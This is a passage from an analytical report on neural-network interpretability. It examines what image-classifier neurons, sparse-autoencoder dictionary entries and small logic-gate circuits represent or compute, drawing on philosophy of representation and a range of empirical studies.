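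On the first condition, he objects that an overlap score of 0.04 is a very low threshold, and that even the best examples in Network Dissection reach only about 0.3. In ResNet, which had the most interpretable neurons of the networks tested, only a small fraction of neurons met the threshold, and about three quarters of the concepts had no matching neuron. Other concepts had too many, such as "airplane", which matched up to 37 neurons.

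The scoring method explains some of this. Each neuron keeps only its top 0.5% of places, so if a concept covers 2% of the total area in the image collection, a neuron that fired only on that concept could score at most 0.5/2 = 0.25. A fairly good detector of a common concept can therefore get a low score. This limit doesn't explain a score of 0.04 on something rare, and Freiesleben is right that the threshold has no stated justification.

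His second condition is harder for single neurons to meet. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured how much each neuron contributes to classification. Freiesleben reports that removing neurons had little effect on overall accuracy, while the loss for a particular class averaged around 8% and reached 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane neurons would probably do little harm to the recognition of airplanes, but he cites no experiment that did this. If the 37 neurons carry the same content, removing one should do little harm, but removing all of them might do a lot. The ablations are therefore evidence against a single neuron being *the* vehicle for "airplane", but they don't rule out the group.

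Freiesleben's last argument is that networks do not need neurons that respond selectively to one class. He cites work by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who added a term to the training procedure that rewarded or penalised such selectivity. Penalising it sometimes improved performance, and rewarding it made performance worse. This shows that networks can do without selective neurons, but not that a network which has them doesn't use them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) argues that networks do use them, on the grounds that many interpretable neurons emerge in state-of-the-art models and that observing and manipulating them reveals how a classifier breaks a scene into visual concepts. The most defensible view between these positions is that some neurons carry recognisable content, many don't, and nobody can assume in advance that a given neuron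 is a unit of meaning.

### Dictionaries of directions

Researchers call a sparse autoencoder's list of directions its dictionary, and write each rebuilt set of activations as a sum of a few entries:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*e*₁ + *z*₂*e*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*e*ₘ

The *e*'s are the directions, the *z*'s are how strongly each one is active, and most of the *z*'s are zero. A common version, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest *z*'s. There can be many more directions than neurons, so in principle every content in superposition can have its own direction, which no rotation could achieve.

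Researchers look for a dictionary in which few entries are active for each image, hoping to settle the choice of axes that the rotation argument left open. This requirement couldn't settle it in the two-neuron example, because each choice of axes was simple for one photograph and complicated for the other. Over millions of images, one dictionary may meet the requirement better than the rest, but the researcher still chooses how many entries it has, and that number affects what the entries are.

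This causes feature splitting. An entry in a small dictionary is often replaced by several narrower entries in a larger one. In the dog classifier, one entry for floppy ears might become separate entries for long hanging ears, folded ears and spaniel ears. A related problem occurs when a narrow entry activates in place of a broad one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary for a language model in which an entry for words starting with L may not activate on "lion", because "lion" has its own entry.

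As Williams and colleagues point out, researchers have no principled basis for choosing between the coarse dictionary and the fine one, but this is a defect only if we assume that a network has one true decomposition. Splitting might also just reflect different levels of detail, since an ear can be both floppy and a spaniel's. The "lion" example is harder to excuse, because the description "this entry responds to words starting with L" is false if the entry doesn't respond to one of those words.

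### The same data, a different dictionary

Dictionaries of the same length can also disagree. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on one language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights. They matched entries between the two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity, first comparing how each autoencoder detects an entry and then how it writes the entry back. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in both comparisons and both similarities were at least 0.7. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so matching directions could be up to about 45 degrees apart.

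Even so, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for Pythia-160m shared only 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unshared entries were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its behaviour well, but the entry it was paired with in the second dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words.

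More recent results are more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of about 16,000 entries, and measured how often each entry reappeared in the other 95 dictionaries. The average was about 75%. Roughly half the entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures cannot be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's because the models and dictionary sizes differ and the newer test compares only the directions that the autoencoder writes back. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

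Gerasimov and colleagues also measured how much the unstable entries matter by removing stable and unstable entries in separate tests. Stable entries fire about two and a half times as often, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Removing the unstable entries still did far less damage to the rebuilt activations and to the model's prediction of the next word.

The researchers' explanation for the instability again uses the rotation argument. Individual unstable entries rarely reappeared, but the region of activation space they covered together did. To show how this can happen, the researchers made artificial activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions could point anywhere in the space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. Entries for the 20 reappeared only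 about a quarter of the time, because each run divided up the plane differently. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not account for every unstable entry in a real model.

### Stability in vision models, and what it is worth

These results come from language models, but image models have the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on five vision models. In one comparison, the second most important entry for "rabbit" had no good counterpart in another run, where the nearest match had a similarity of 0.58.

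Their remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires each entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. An ordinary autoencoder can place its entries anywhere in activation space, including regions that no photograph produces. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so the researchers first summarised them as 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each entry lie a short distance from such an average.

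The table gives results for DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Stability is the average similarity of paired dictionary entries across runs. Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF are older methods for building dictionaries.

| Method | Stability | Variation in activations rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Original sparse autoencoder | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
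| Convex-NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The archetypal version is clearly a better tool than TopK, because it is much more stable and rebuilds the activations about as well. Does that make its entries the classifier's real units?

Stability alone can't show that, because it is too easy to achieve. A method that always returned the layer's own neurons would be perfectly stable, and so would one that always returned the same arbitrary rotation of them. Convex-NMF is the most stable method in the table, but it loses nearly half of the variation. The archetypal method gets its stability from a constraint the researchers imposed. In their published code, each entry also starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres share a starting point. The constraint may be sensible, but it breaks ties between dictionaries just as choosing the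 shorter label broke the tie between "floppy ear" and "flap of fur".

Stability still helps to detect accidental results. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, but automatically written descriptions of the entries could still score well. A reader who had only the descriptions might have mistaken the random network for a trained one.

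Better evidence for a dictionary would connect it to something the network uses. Fel and colleagues took a step towards this by using a classifier's final layer, which has one direction for each class. They measured how closely the nearest dictionary entry matched each direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a ResNet and the largest dictionaries, the average was 0.31 with TopK and 0.62 with the relaxed archetypal version. This is real support, but it concerns directions for whole classes, such as "basset hound", and gives little evidence about parts such as ears.

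The researchers also showed image models collages of four objects and checked whether each object had a dictionary entry that tracked it. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal version averaged 94% accuracy and TopK averaged 81%. But they gave each dictionary as many entries as there were kinds of object, which nobody knows for a real network.

### Vehicles in brains and in classifiers

Neuroscientists face a version of the same problem. Some philosophers hold that the content of a neural representation depends partly on our explanatory interests, while its vehicle is a real pattern in the brain. Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that they have not justified the second claim. The usual evidence that a pattern is real is that researchers can find it again at other times, in other brains and with other instruments. But to find it again, they must know what counts as the same pattern.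 If a neuron responds to a tilted bar, the vehicle might be each electrical spike, the sequence of spikes or the average firing rate. If the vehicle is a group of neurons, researchers must decide which neurons belong to it.

In practice, neuroscientists smooth out the differences, for instance by averaging the activity of a region. Mace accepts this as good science but denies that it proves the philosophers right, because the brain may not use the smoothed pattern. A better instrument wouldn't help, because checking that it detects real vehicles would require already knowing what some of them are.

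Mace's post on the same argument, *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, distinguishes between blurry boundaries and having several candidates. Candidates for the vehicle of a memory include molecules, synapses and groups of neurons. Choosing between them is hard partly because any intervention in a brain changes several things at once. She describes these indeterminacies as gaps in our knowledge, so in this report's terms they are cases of underdetermination.

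Much of this does not apply to an image classifier. A researcher can record every activation exactly and change one neuron while holding the rest of its layer fixed. She can also rerun the same photograph later on identical weights and find the same neuron again.

The problem returns when she compares dictionaries or networks. Neuron 212 in one network need not do the same job as neuron 212 in another, and two dictionary entries are "the same" only by some standard of similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter standard than 0.7 lowers the stable share and raises the unstable one for every type of autoencoder they tested. This is a measured example of the blurry boundary Mace describes. Her point about instruments also applies, because researchers can check a dictionary method against artificial data whose directions they chose, but success there does not guarantee success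 on a real network.

Even exact interventions don't fully separate the candidate interpretations, because the candidates overlap. Moving an activation by 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) changes one neuron by 3 and the other by 4. If the classification then switches from "beagle" to "basset hound", the result is equally good evidence for the direction and for the pair of neurons. Further interventions can help, such as moving the activation at right angles to that direction and checking whether the classification changes.

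Mace adapts criteria that the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed in 2007 for artificial networks. A type of vehicle should capture how the network performs its task, abstract from particular weights and activation patterns, be shareable by networks trained on the same task, and help explain success on new examples. A numbered neuron fails the second criterion. A region of activation space that later layers use in the same way in many networks could meet all four, even if no individual direction inside it did.

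There may still be a fact about which parts of the network carry meaning. There was one in the artificial example, because the researchers had put the 20 directions in the plane themselves. Ordinary training failed to find these directions, but Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of them with an additional test, which grouped the examples in which only one unstable entry was active. With a real classifier, researchers don't know in advance which directions, if any, are there to be found. If its later layers respond only to an activation's position in the plane, and nothing in how the network produces or uses that position favours one pair of axes, then choosing axes would only relabel the same positions, and the whole plane would be the best candidate for what carries the meaning.

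## What an internal state of an image classifier stands for

In the table of six photographs, one neuron in the dog classifier fired strongly only on the three dogs whose hanging ears were visible. Researchers who agree that this neuron is a vehicle can still disagree about its content.

### Six readings of one neuron

The neuron might stand for any of these:

- a floppy ear
- a dog of certain breeds, such as bassets, Labradors and beagles
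- a texture, such as the short, soft fur on a hanging ear
- a photograph of a floppy-eared dog, as opposed to the dog itself
- a pattern of pixels
- a disjunction, such as "floppy ear or tuft of fur on the cheek"

The existing photographs already count against the breed reading, because the neuron did not respond to the Labrador seen from behind. Someone who favours that reading has to say that the neuron missed one. New images would be a better test of the first three readings, which predict different activations:

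| New image | Floppy ear | Certain breeds | Ear-fur texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basset hound, edited to have upright ears | low | high | high |
| Woollen toy dog with hanging ears | high | low | low |
| Sheet of basset-ear fur with no outline | low | low | high |

The edited basset's ears no longer hang, so it distinguishes the "floppy ear" reading from the other two. The sheet of fur distinguishes the breed reading from the texture reading.

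A neuron that activates on images of floppy ears could stand for "floppy ear" or "picture of a floppy ear". No image can distinguish these readings, because the network receives only pictures. They differ only in which activations count as mistakes. A computer-generated image of a basset hound shows an ear, but no real ear exists, so the same activation is a mistake on the first reading and correct on the second.

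Let *P* be the set of all pixel grids that push the activation above 5. The pixel reading, "a grid in *P*", is even harder to refute because it fits every image by definition, but no one can use it to predict a response without running the network. The disjunction has a similar advantage, since it counts the neuron's apparent mistake about the earless dog with tufted cheeks as a correct response. Testing more images can show what the neuron responds to, but determining which responses are mistakes requires a theory of what gives a state its content.

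### Four theories of content

Hacohen and Vishne note in *Neural Representations Without Original Content* that practically every theory requires some objective correspondence between a vehicle and what it represents. Most add another condition, such as an effect on later components, a function, or a similarity of structure.

If correspondence were enough, the neuron would stand for whatever its activation carries information about. In the table, a high activation is poor evidence of a Labrador but good evidence of hanging ears, and equally good evidence of a dog, a picture of a dog and ear fur. This theory also makes error impossible. If the neuron fires on tufts too, its firing carries the information that there is an ear or a tuft, so it would stand for "ear or tuft" and firing on a tuft would be correct.

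According to a theory based on use, what the activation stands for depends on what later layers do with it. Suppose they raise the probabilities of floppy-eared breeds when the neuron fires, but only if other neurons detect a dog's face nearby. Ear fur without a face would then have no effect on the classifier's answer, which counts against the texture reading. Use is less helpful for deciding whether the neuron stands for floppy ears or floppy-eared breeds. Raising the probability of "basset hound" is appropriate if the dog is a basset, and a floppy ear is only evidence that it is.

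Function gives a better account of mistakes. Training repeatedly changes each weight *w* by a small step:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the network's error on some training photographs and *η* sets the size of the step. On this theory, the neuron's function is whatever it did that lowered the error, and its content is the condition that made this useful. If no training photograph showed an earless dog with tufted cheeks, tufts played no part in shaping the neuron, and firing on such a dog is a mistake.

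If two properties always occurred together in training, the training history can't establish which one an internal state represents. Hacohen and Vishne cite the standard example of a frog catching flies, whose internal state might represent flies, food, or small, dark, moving objects. They are willing to accept a disjunction of these. A researcher with a classifier can at least search the training photographs for cases that separate the properties. If the photographs include upright-eared dogs with thick fur beside the face, and training lowered the neuron's response to them, the neuron's function favours the interpretation "floppy ear" over "flap of fur".

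Structural theories compare relations among internal states with relations among things in the world. The neuron's activation rises with the amount of hanging ear in view, which suggests that it represents how much of the ear is visible. But the activation may also rise with the area of ear fur in the picture. A single neuron provides only one ordering to compare, so both interpretations could fit.

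Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, doubts that scientists have good general grounds for assigning such detailed contents to hidden units. He contrasts a linear regression, in which nearly every variable corresponds to something observed, with a lattice model of a fluid. The latter captures large-scale flow even though many of its parts match nothing in particular in a real fluid. Duede thinks deep networks are more like the lattice model. His conclusion is about the evidence in general, so there could still be good evidence about a particular neuron. But it implies that accurate breed labels alone are no reason to think that the parts of the network correspond to parts of dogs.

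Combining use with function could rule out the texture reading, the breed reading and many disjunctions. It would still leave both "floppy ear" and "photograph of a floppy ear", since the network saw ears only in photographs during training. If content depends only on use and training history, it is plausibly indeterminate which of the two the state stands for. A researcher who thinks other facts matter will disagree, and experiments on the network can't settle which theory of content she should adopt.

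### The airplane in the hangar

Bau and colleagues reported that a network trained to classify scenes had learned to detect airplanes because airplanes help identify airfields and hangars. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) accepts such results as evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, but he has two objections to the label "airplane".

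The first problem is that the method picks the best match from a fixed list of concepts, and the right one may not be on the list. Philosophers call this the argument from a bad lot. Letting people inspect the images removes the restriction, but the same region of a picture can have several meanings. Räz suggests that the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane.

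Räz calls this a version of Quine's indeterminacy, but it looks more like underdetermination. A researcher could test the competing interpretations by showing the network a steel pipe behind a railing, or a plane with a matt black body. "Airplane" and "undetached airplane part" would be a closer parallel to Quine's rabbit, because no picture shows one without the other.

Räz proposes combining methods that could fail for different reasons. One method might optimise an artificial image, while another finds the direction that separates a user's examples of airplanes from random images. If both indicate airplanes, researchers should be more confident in that interpretation. He admits that the combination is only as good as its methods, which he says all rely on limited sets of examples, so agreement between them doesn't remove that weakness. His other proposal, to use synthetic images with labelled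 parts, seems more promising here because researchers could generate images that show tubes and wings separately.

### What a visualisation leaves out

Feature visualisation produces an image directly from the neuron, so it seems to avoid the choice of examples. But if the computer can change the pixels freely, the result is often unreadable noise. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalising fine detail or restricting the search to pictures that an image generator can produce.

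These constraints make the image easier to interpret by ruling out other images, including some that activate the neuron more strongly. Räz warns that the constraints can introduce artefacts, so if a visualisation looks like a floppy ear, some of that appearance may come from them.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes visualisations in the same way as photographs. They used the output neurons of InceptionV1 because each has a known class. At every layer, they measured the similarity between the activations for a visualisation and those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

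Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0. In those layers, a visualisation of "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose in the last third. An image can therefore activate the right output neuron without showing how the network normally activates it. The test covered only output neurons, so the result may differ for neurons in middle layers.

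The researchers also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a visualisation. At best, it gives the images that produce a neuron's highest and lowest activations, *f*max and *f*min, along with those two values. Someone who always guesses the midpoint will be wrong by at most

(*f*max − *f*min) / 2

For neural networks in general, no rule for predicting a neuron's activations from its visualisation can guarantee a smaller maximum error, because for any rule, some other neuron with the same visualisation makes it wrong by at least this much on some image. This is a worst case, and such a neuron may never occur in practice. Still, the image that activates a neuron most strongly does not determine how the neuron responds to ordinary images of dogs. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on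 photographs. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses and checking those hypotheses by other methods.

### Texture or shape

A choice like the one between "floppy ear" and "ear-fur texture" also arises for whole networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, sorted the images into 16 categories.

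Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 31.2% for GoogLeNet, the network in which Olah and colleagues found floppy-ear detectors. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on pictures whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. So the preference for texture depended on the training images, and the architecture did not force it.

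Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, contest the original conclusion on three grounds:

- The "texture" in the mixed images also contained colour and pieces of shape.
- It filled the background as well as the object, so the networks received more of it.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

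They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They smoothed surface detail to weaken texture and converted images to greyscale to remove colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text.

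| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

On these figures, the basic ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. But part of the gap may reflect a difference in how much of each cue Burgert and colleagues removed. In a check with nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture by their own measure, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue, and that shuffling adds artificial edges. However, when they weakened two cues at once, accuracy held up best when they left shape intact, which supports their conclusion.

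The two teams also distinguish shape from texture differently. In the 2018 study, many bottles side by side count as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to call small, repeated shapes. The rest is underdetermination, which better-matched images could reduce.

Which cue a network uses is also a separate question from which cues its layers contain. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports probe tests on networks that mostly classified images by texture. Probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers could identify an image's shape with 77.9% accuracy and its texture with 65.6%. A theory of content based on information and one based on use could give different answers here about what the same layer stands for.

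None of these experiments shows what a single neuron stands for. A network that relies mostly on local shape can still contain a neuron that responds to ear fur, and the three new images proposed for the dog classifier would test that directly.

### Neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) treat a neuron as a reason that supports some propositions and counts against others, with a numerical strength for each. This suits polysemantic neurons, which can support several propositions at once, because a neuron doesn't need a single label.

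The method starts with a set of situations, such as images paired with their correct labels. The neuron's reasons vector *r* lists its activation in each situation. A prior *b* gives each situation a probability before anyone looks at the neuron, and the activations then update it:

*b*′(situation *k*) = *e*^(*r*ₖ) · *b*(situation *k*) / the sum of the same product over all situations

A proposition *A* is the set of situations in which it is true. The neuron's strength for *A* is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change:

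strength = ½ · log( [*b*′(*A*) / *b*′(not *A*)] ÷ [*b*(*A*) / *b*(not *A*)] )

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested this on LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using 1,024 image-label pairs and equal prior probabilities. Strengths were low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. Each output neuron provided strong evidence for its own digit and against the others.

They also intervened on a hidden layer. For each digit, they took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against it and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. The network then always stopped predicting that digit, except when it was a 1. Making the network switch to a chosen digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. The second result is better evidence for the readings, because a large enough disturbance can easily make a network stop giving a correct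 answer.

The calculation also works on the six dog photographs, and it exposes how much depends on the situations and the prior:

| Situations and prior | Strength for "hanging ears in view" | Strength for "Labrador" |
|---|---|---|
| All six photographs, equally likely | 3.22 | −0.50 |
| Basset photograph left out, the rest equally likely | 2.68 | 0.59 |
| All six, basset 1% likely, the rest equally likely | 2.74 | 0.38 |

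The neuron supports "hanging ears in view" every time, but whether it is evidence for or against "Labrador" depends on one photograph. The exponential gives the basset's activation of 9.2 about five times the weight of the Labrador's 7.6. Six photographs is a very small set, and Hornischer and Leitgeb report that their digit results are statistically robust. But even with a larger sample, someone has to choose what to sample, and photographs from dog shows could support a different reading of the same neuron than photographs from animal shelters.

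The method can't distinguish between readings that are true in the same situations. "Floppy ear in view" and "flap of fur beside a face" are true of the same three photographs, so both have a strength of 3.22. Hornischer and Leitgeb allow situations to include further facts, such as what a writer meant by an ambiguous digit. Such facts could make the two readings different propositions, but the neuron's activation would still depend only on the image.

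### Several contents at once

Perhaps researchers needn't choose, because one vehicle can have several contents. Hacohen and Vishne argue that neuroscientists routinely describe groups of brain cells this way. In their schematic example, two neurons respond to a mixture of two properties, *X* and *Y*:

*n*₁ = ½*X* + ½*Y*  and  *n*₂ = ½*X* − ½*Y*

If the activations are 4 and 2, then *X* is their sum, 6, and *Y* is their difference, 2. Working out either property requires both activations. Hacohen and Vishne's main real example is a study of two macaques that judged either the colour or the movement of dots on a screen. The same population of neurons carried information about colour and movement at once, along roughly perpendicular directions in its activation space.

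They then argue that a state representing red is wrong whenever it occurs without red, whatever else is there, so it represents only red. A state can represent both colour and movement only relative to different things, such as two functions. But the state naturally has both functions, they say, and only a researcher's interests can single one out. They conclude that the contents of neural representations depend partly on researchers.

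The last step seems too quick. Hacohen and Vishne compare representation to marriage, since a person could be legally married to one spouse in one country and to a different spouse in another. But the two legal systems make those marriages valid, whether or not anyone focuses on one country. Two functions might fix two contents in the same way. The example may also contain more than one vehicle. If directions can be vehicles, the sum of the activations represents *X* and the difference represents *Y*. Hacohen and Vishne count the whole population as the vehicle because each direction depends on many neurons.

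They limit their conclusion to brains, but the distinction between several contents and one disjunctive content is also useful for classifiers. One InceptionV1 neuron fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. If its content is "cat or car", firing at a car is correct. If it represents cats and also represents cars, the same activation correctly indicates a car but wrongly indicates a cat. How later layers use the activation might favour one account. Having several contents doesn't by itself make a neuron's content indeterminate, because "it represents *X*" and "it represents *Y*" can both be true.

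### Contents without a name

All the readings so far use ordinary words. Cappelen and Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that an AI system could have contents that no human expression matches. They imagine a system that searches medical, weather and traffic records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor and gives as examples some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. These examples may share a real pattern that no existing category captures.

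Cappelen and Dever suggest either finding the human content nearest to the system's, or a part that the two share, or adopting the system's category and giving it a name. If "gloobish" just means "whatever makes the system's red light flash", the name adds little understanding. People would need to use the word for the property itself, and Cappelen and Dever are unsure what that would take. They also consider that the facts that give AI states their contents may differ from those that give human words their meanings. But they don't accept just any facts, and they reject the idea that quartz crystals could make a pet rock say that it's snowing.

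Cappelen and Dever argue only that such a content is possible, and they give no example of a neuron that has one. An unfamiliar set of top images is weak evidence for one, because a polysemantic neuron or a poor dictionary entry would produce a similar set. It would be better evidence if people who studied examples learned to predict the neuron's response to new images, even though they couldn't describe what the images have in common.

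What a neuron represents could also look indeterminate when it isn't, because English has no exact name for it. Suppose the neuron in the dog classifier represents a property that "floppy ear" and "hanging fold of fur" each describe only roughly. The two labels might fit equally well and conflict on a few images, and there might be no better English label. There would still be a fact about what the neuron represents, and both labels would be slightly wrong.

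## Which computation the network carries out

When a network's inputs and outputs are only 0s and 1s, researchers can state exactly what it computes without searching for the right English word, and they can check their statement on every input. They may still disagree about the steps between input and output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations, and counted how many passed the field's tests.

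Their main example is "exclusive or", or XOR, which takes two inputs, A and B, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to look for A without B, look for B without A, and give 1 if either turns up. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the two formulas are:

(A ∨ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B)

(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B)

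| A | B | A ∨ B | A ∧ B | First formula | A ∧ ¬B | ¬A ∧ B | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate results differ. A network that uses the first formula should have some part that tracks whether both inputs are 1, while a network that uses the second doesn't need one.

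### Circuit first or algorithm first

A researcher can look for the circuit first. She keeps some of the neurons and connections, deletes the rest, and runs what remains as a network of its own. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which this circuit *S* and the whole network *g* disagree:

circuit error = 1 − (number of inputs *x* for which *S*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)) / (number of inputs)

A perfect circuit has an error of zero. To interpret one, a researcher picks a threshold for each neuron, counts activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and assigns the neuron a logic gate such as "and" or "or". The mapping from activations to values is consistent if running the network up to a neuron and reading off its value always gives the same result as reading off the values of the neurons that feed it and applying the gate.

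Alternatively, she can start with an algorithm and look for neurons that might hold its intermediate results. The usual measure here is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. She takes two inputs, a base and a source, runs the network on the source, and records the candidate neuron's activation. She then runs the network on the base with that activation patched in, makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and compares the outputs:

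IIA = (number of base–source pairs on which the outputs agree) / (number of pairs)

Two binary variables have four combinations of values, which give 16 pairs of base and source inputs. A network might compute the first formula and have one neuron for A ∧ B. A researcher who thinks this neuron holds ¬A ∧ B, from the second formula, runs the network on the base (0, 0) and patches in the neuron's activation from the source (0, 1). She expects an output of 1 but gets 0, because neither base input is 1. Her interpretation predicts the output correctly for 10 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 0.625, while the correct interpretation scores 1.

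### Counting the candidates

The XOR network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which connections to keep. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 altogether. Starting instead from candidate algorithms, they tried only two, and both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways. This count includes only "minimal" mappings, leaving out any that a more inclusive mapping already covers.

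They repeated the search on networks of different sizes, training each to compute a single logic gate. These are the median counts, excluding networks for which a search found nothing:

| | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations, circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect minimal mappings, algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

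Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the counts fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, then didn't change significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decrease, since computing more gates leaves a network less spare capacity. Longer training reduced the counts only slightly, and even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

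### Handwritten digits

Méloux and colleagues also trained a network on a more realistic image task, telling handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. The network takes 784 pixel values, passes them through two layers of 128 neurons and three layers of 3, and outputs a single number. They split it after the first layer of 3 and searched only the second part, using the activations the first part produced for the training images. They found 3,209 valid circuits.

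Their claim about the whole network depends on whether the first part contains a valid circuit. If it does, joining that circuit to each of the 3,209 circuits gives at least 3,209 for the whole network. If it doesn't, they say, the whole network has none. The first part seems to contain one automatically, because their definition lets a circuit include every component, and the complete first part reproduces its own output exactly.

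But the circuits this guarantees differ only in the last 21 of about 117,000 connections. The search didn't cover the part that turns pixels into three numbers, where anything like a stroke or a loop would have to appear. It also didn't assign logic gates or any other meaning to the last part. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the 3,209 circuits use the same three numbers in much the same way. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the problem seems to persist at a much larger scale, but this result isn't enough to support that conclusion.

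### How many of the rivals are real

Some of these thousands of interpretations might be the same explanation written differently. To avoid counting such duplicates, Méloux and colleagues ignored any difference that came from swapping 0 and 1 in the circuit-first search, and left out trivial variations such as negated gates when they listed algorithms. Their detailed results for a second XOR network suggest that some duplicates remained.

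One circuit in that network has two neurons in each hidden layer, and 24 interpretations. Interpretations 1 and 2 in the list agree about all four hidden neurons and differ only about the output. According to interpretation 1, the output is 1 whenever the first neuron of the second hidden layer is 0, whatever the value of the second neuron. Interpretation 2 also requires the second neuron to be 1. The two disagree only when both neurons are 0, and no input produces that state. A researcher could force both neurons to 0 and look at the output, as in the earlier example with two copying nodes. The consistency test doesn't include this experiment, so the tie is a case of non-identifiability and may not be indeterminacy. However, researchers dispute how much one can learn about a network's normal operation from states that never normally occur.

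Numbers 1 and 13 conflict in a more interesting way. Both use the same formula, which combines "not both inputs are 1" with "neither input is 1", but they swap the two neurons in the first hidden layer that compute these. This is possible because the activations of each neuron fall into three groups. For the first neuron they are:

| Inputs | Activation | Value if the boundary is −0.003 | Value if the boundary is 0.321 |
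|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one is 1 | between the boundaries | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower boundary the neuron computes "not both", and with the higher one it computes "neither". These interpretations give opposite values for two of the four ordinary inputs, but the conflict arises only because every neuron has to stand for a 0 or a 1. If the neuron may have three values, one for each group, both gates become coarser descriptions of the same three-valued computation. Méloux and colleagues' definitions allow three values, but their experiments used only two.

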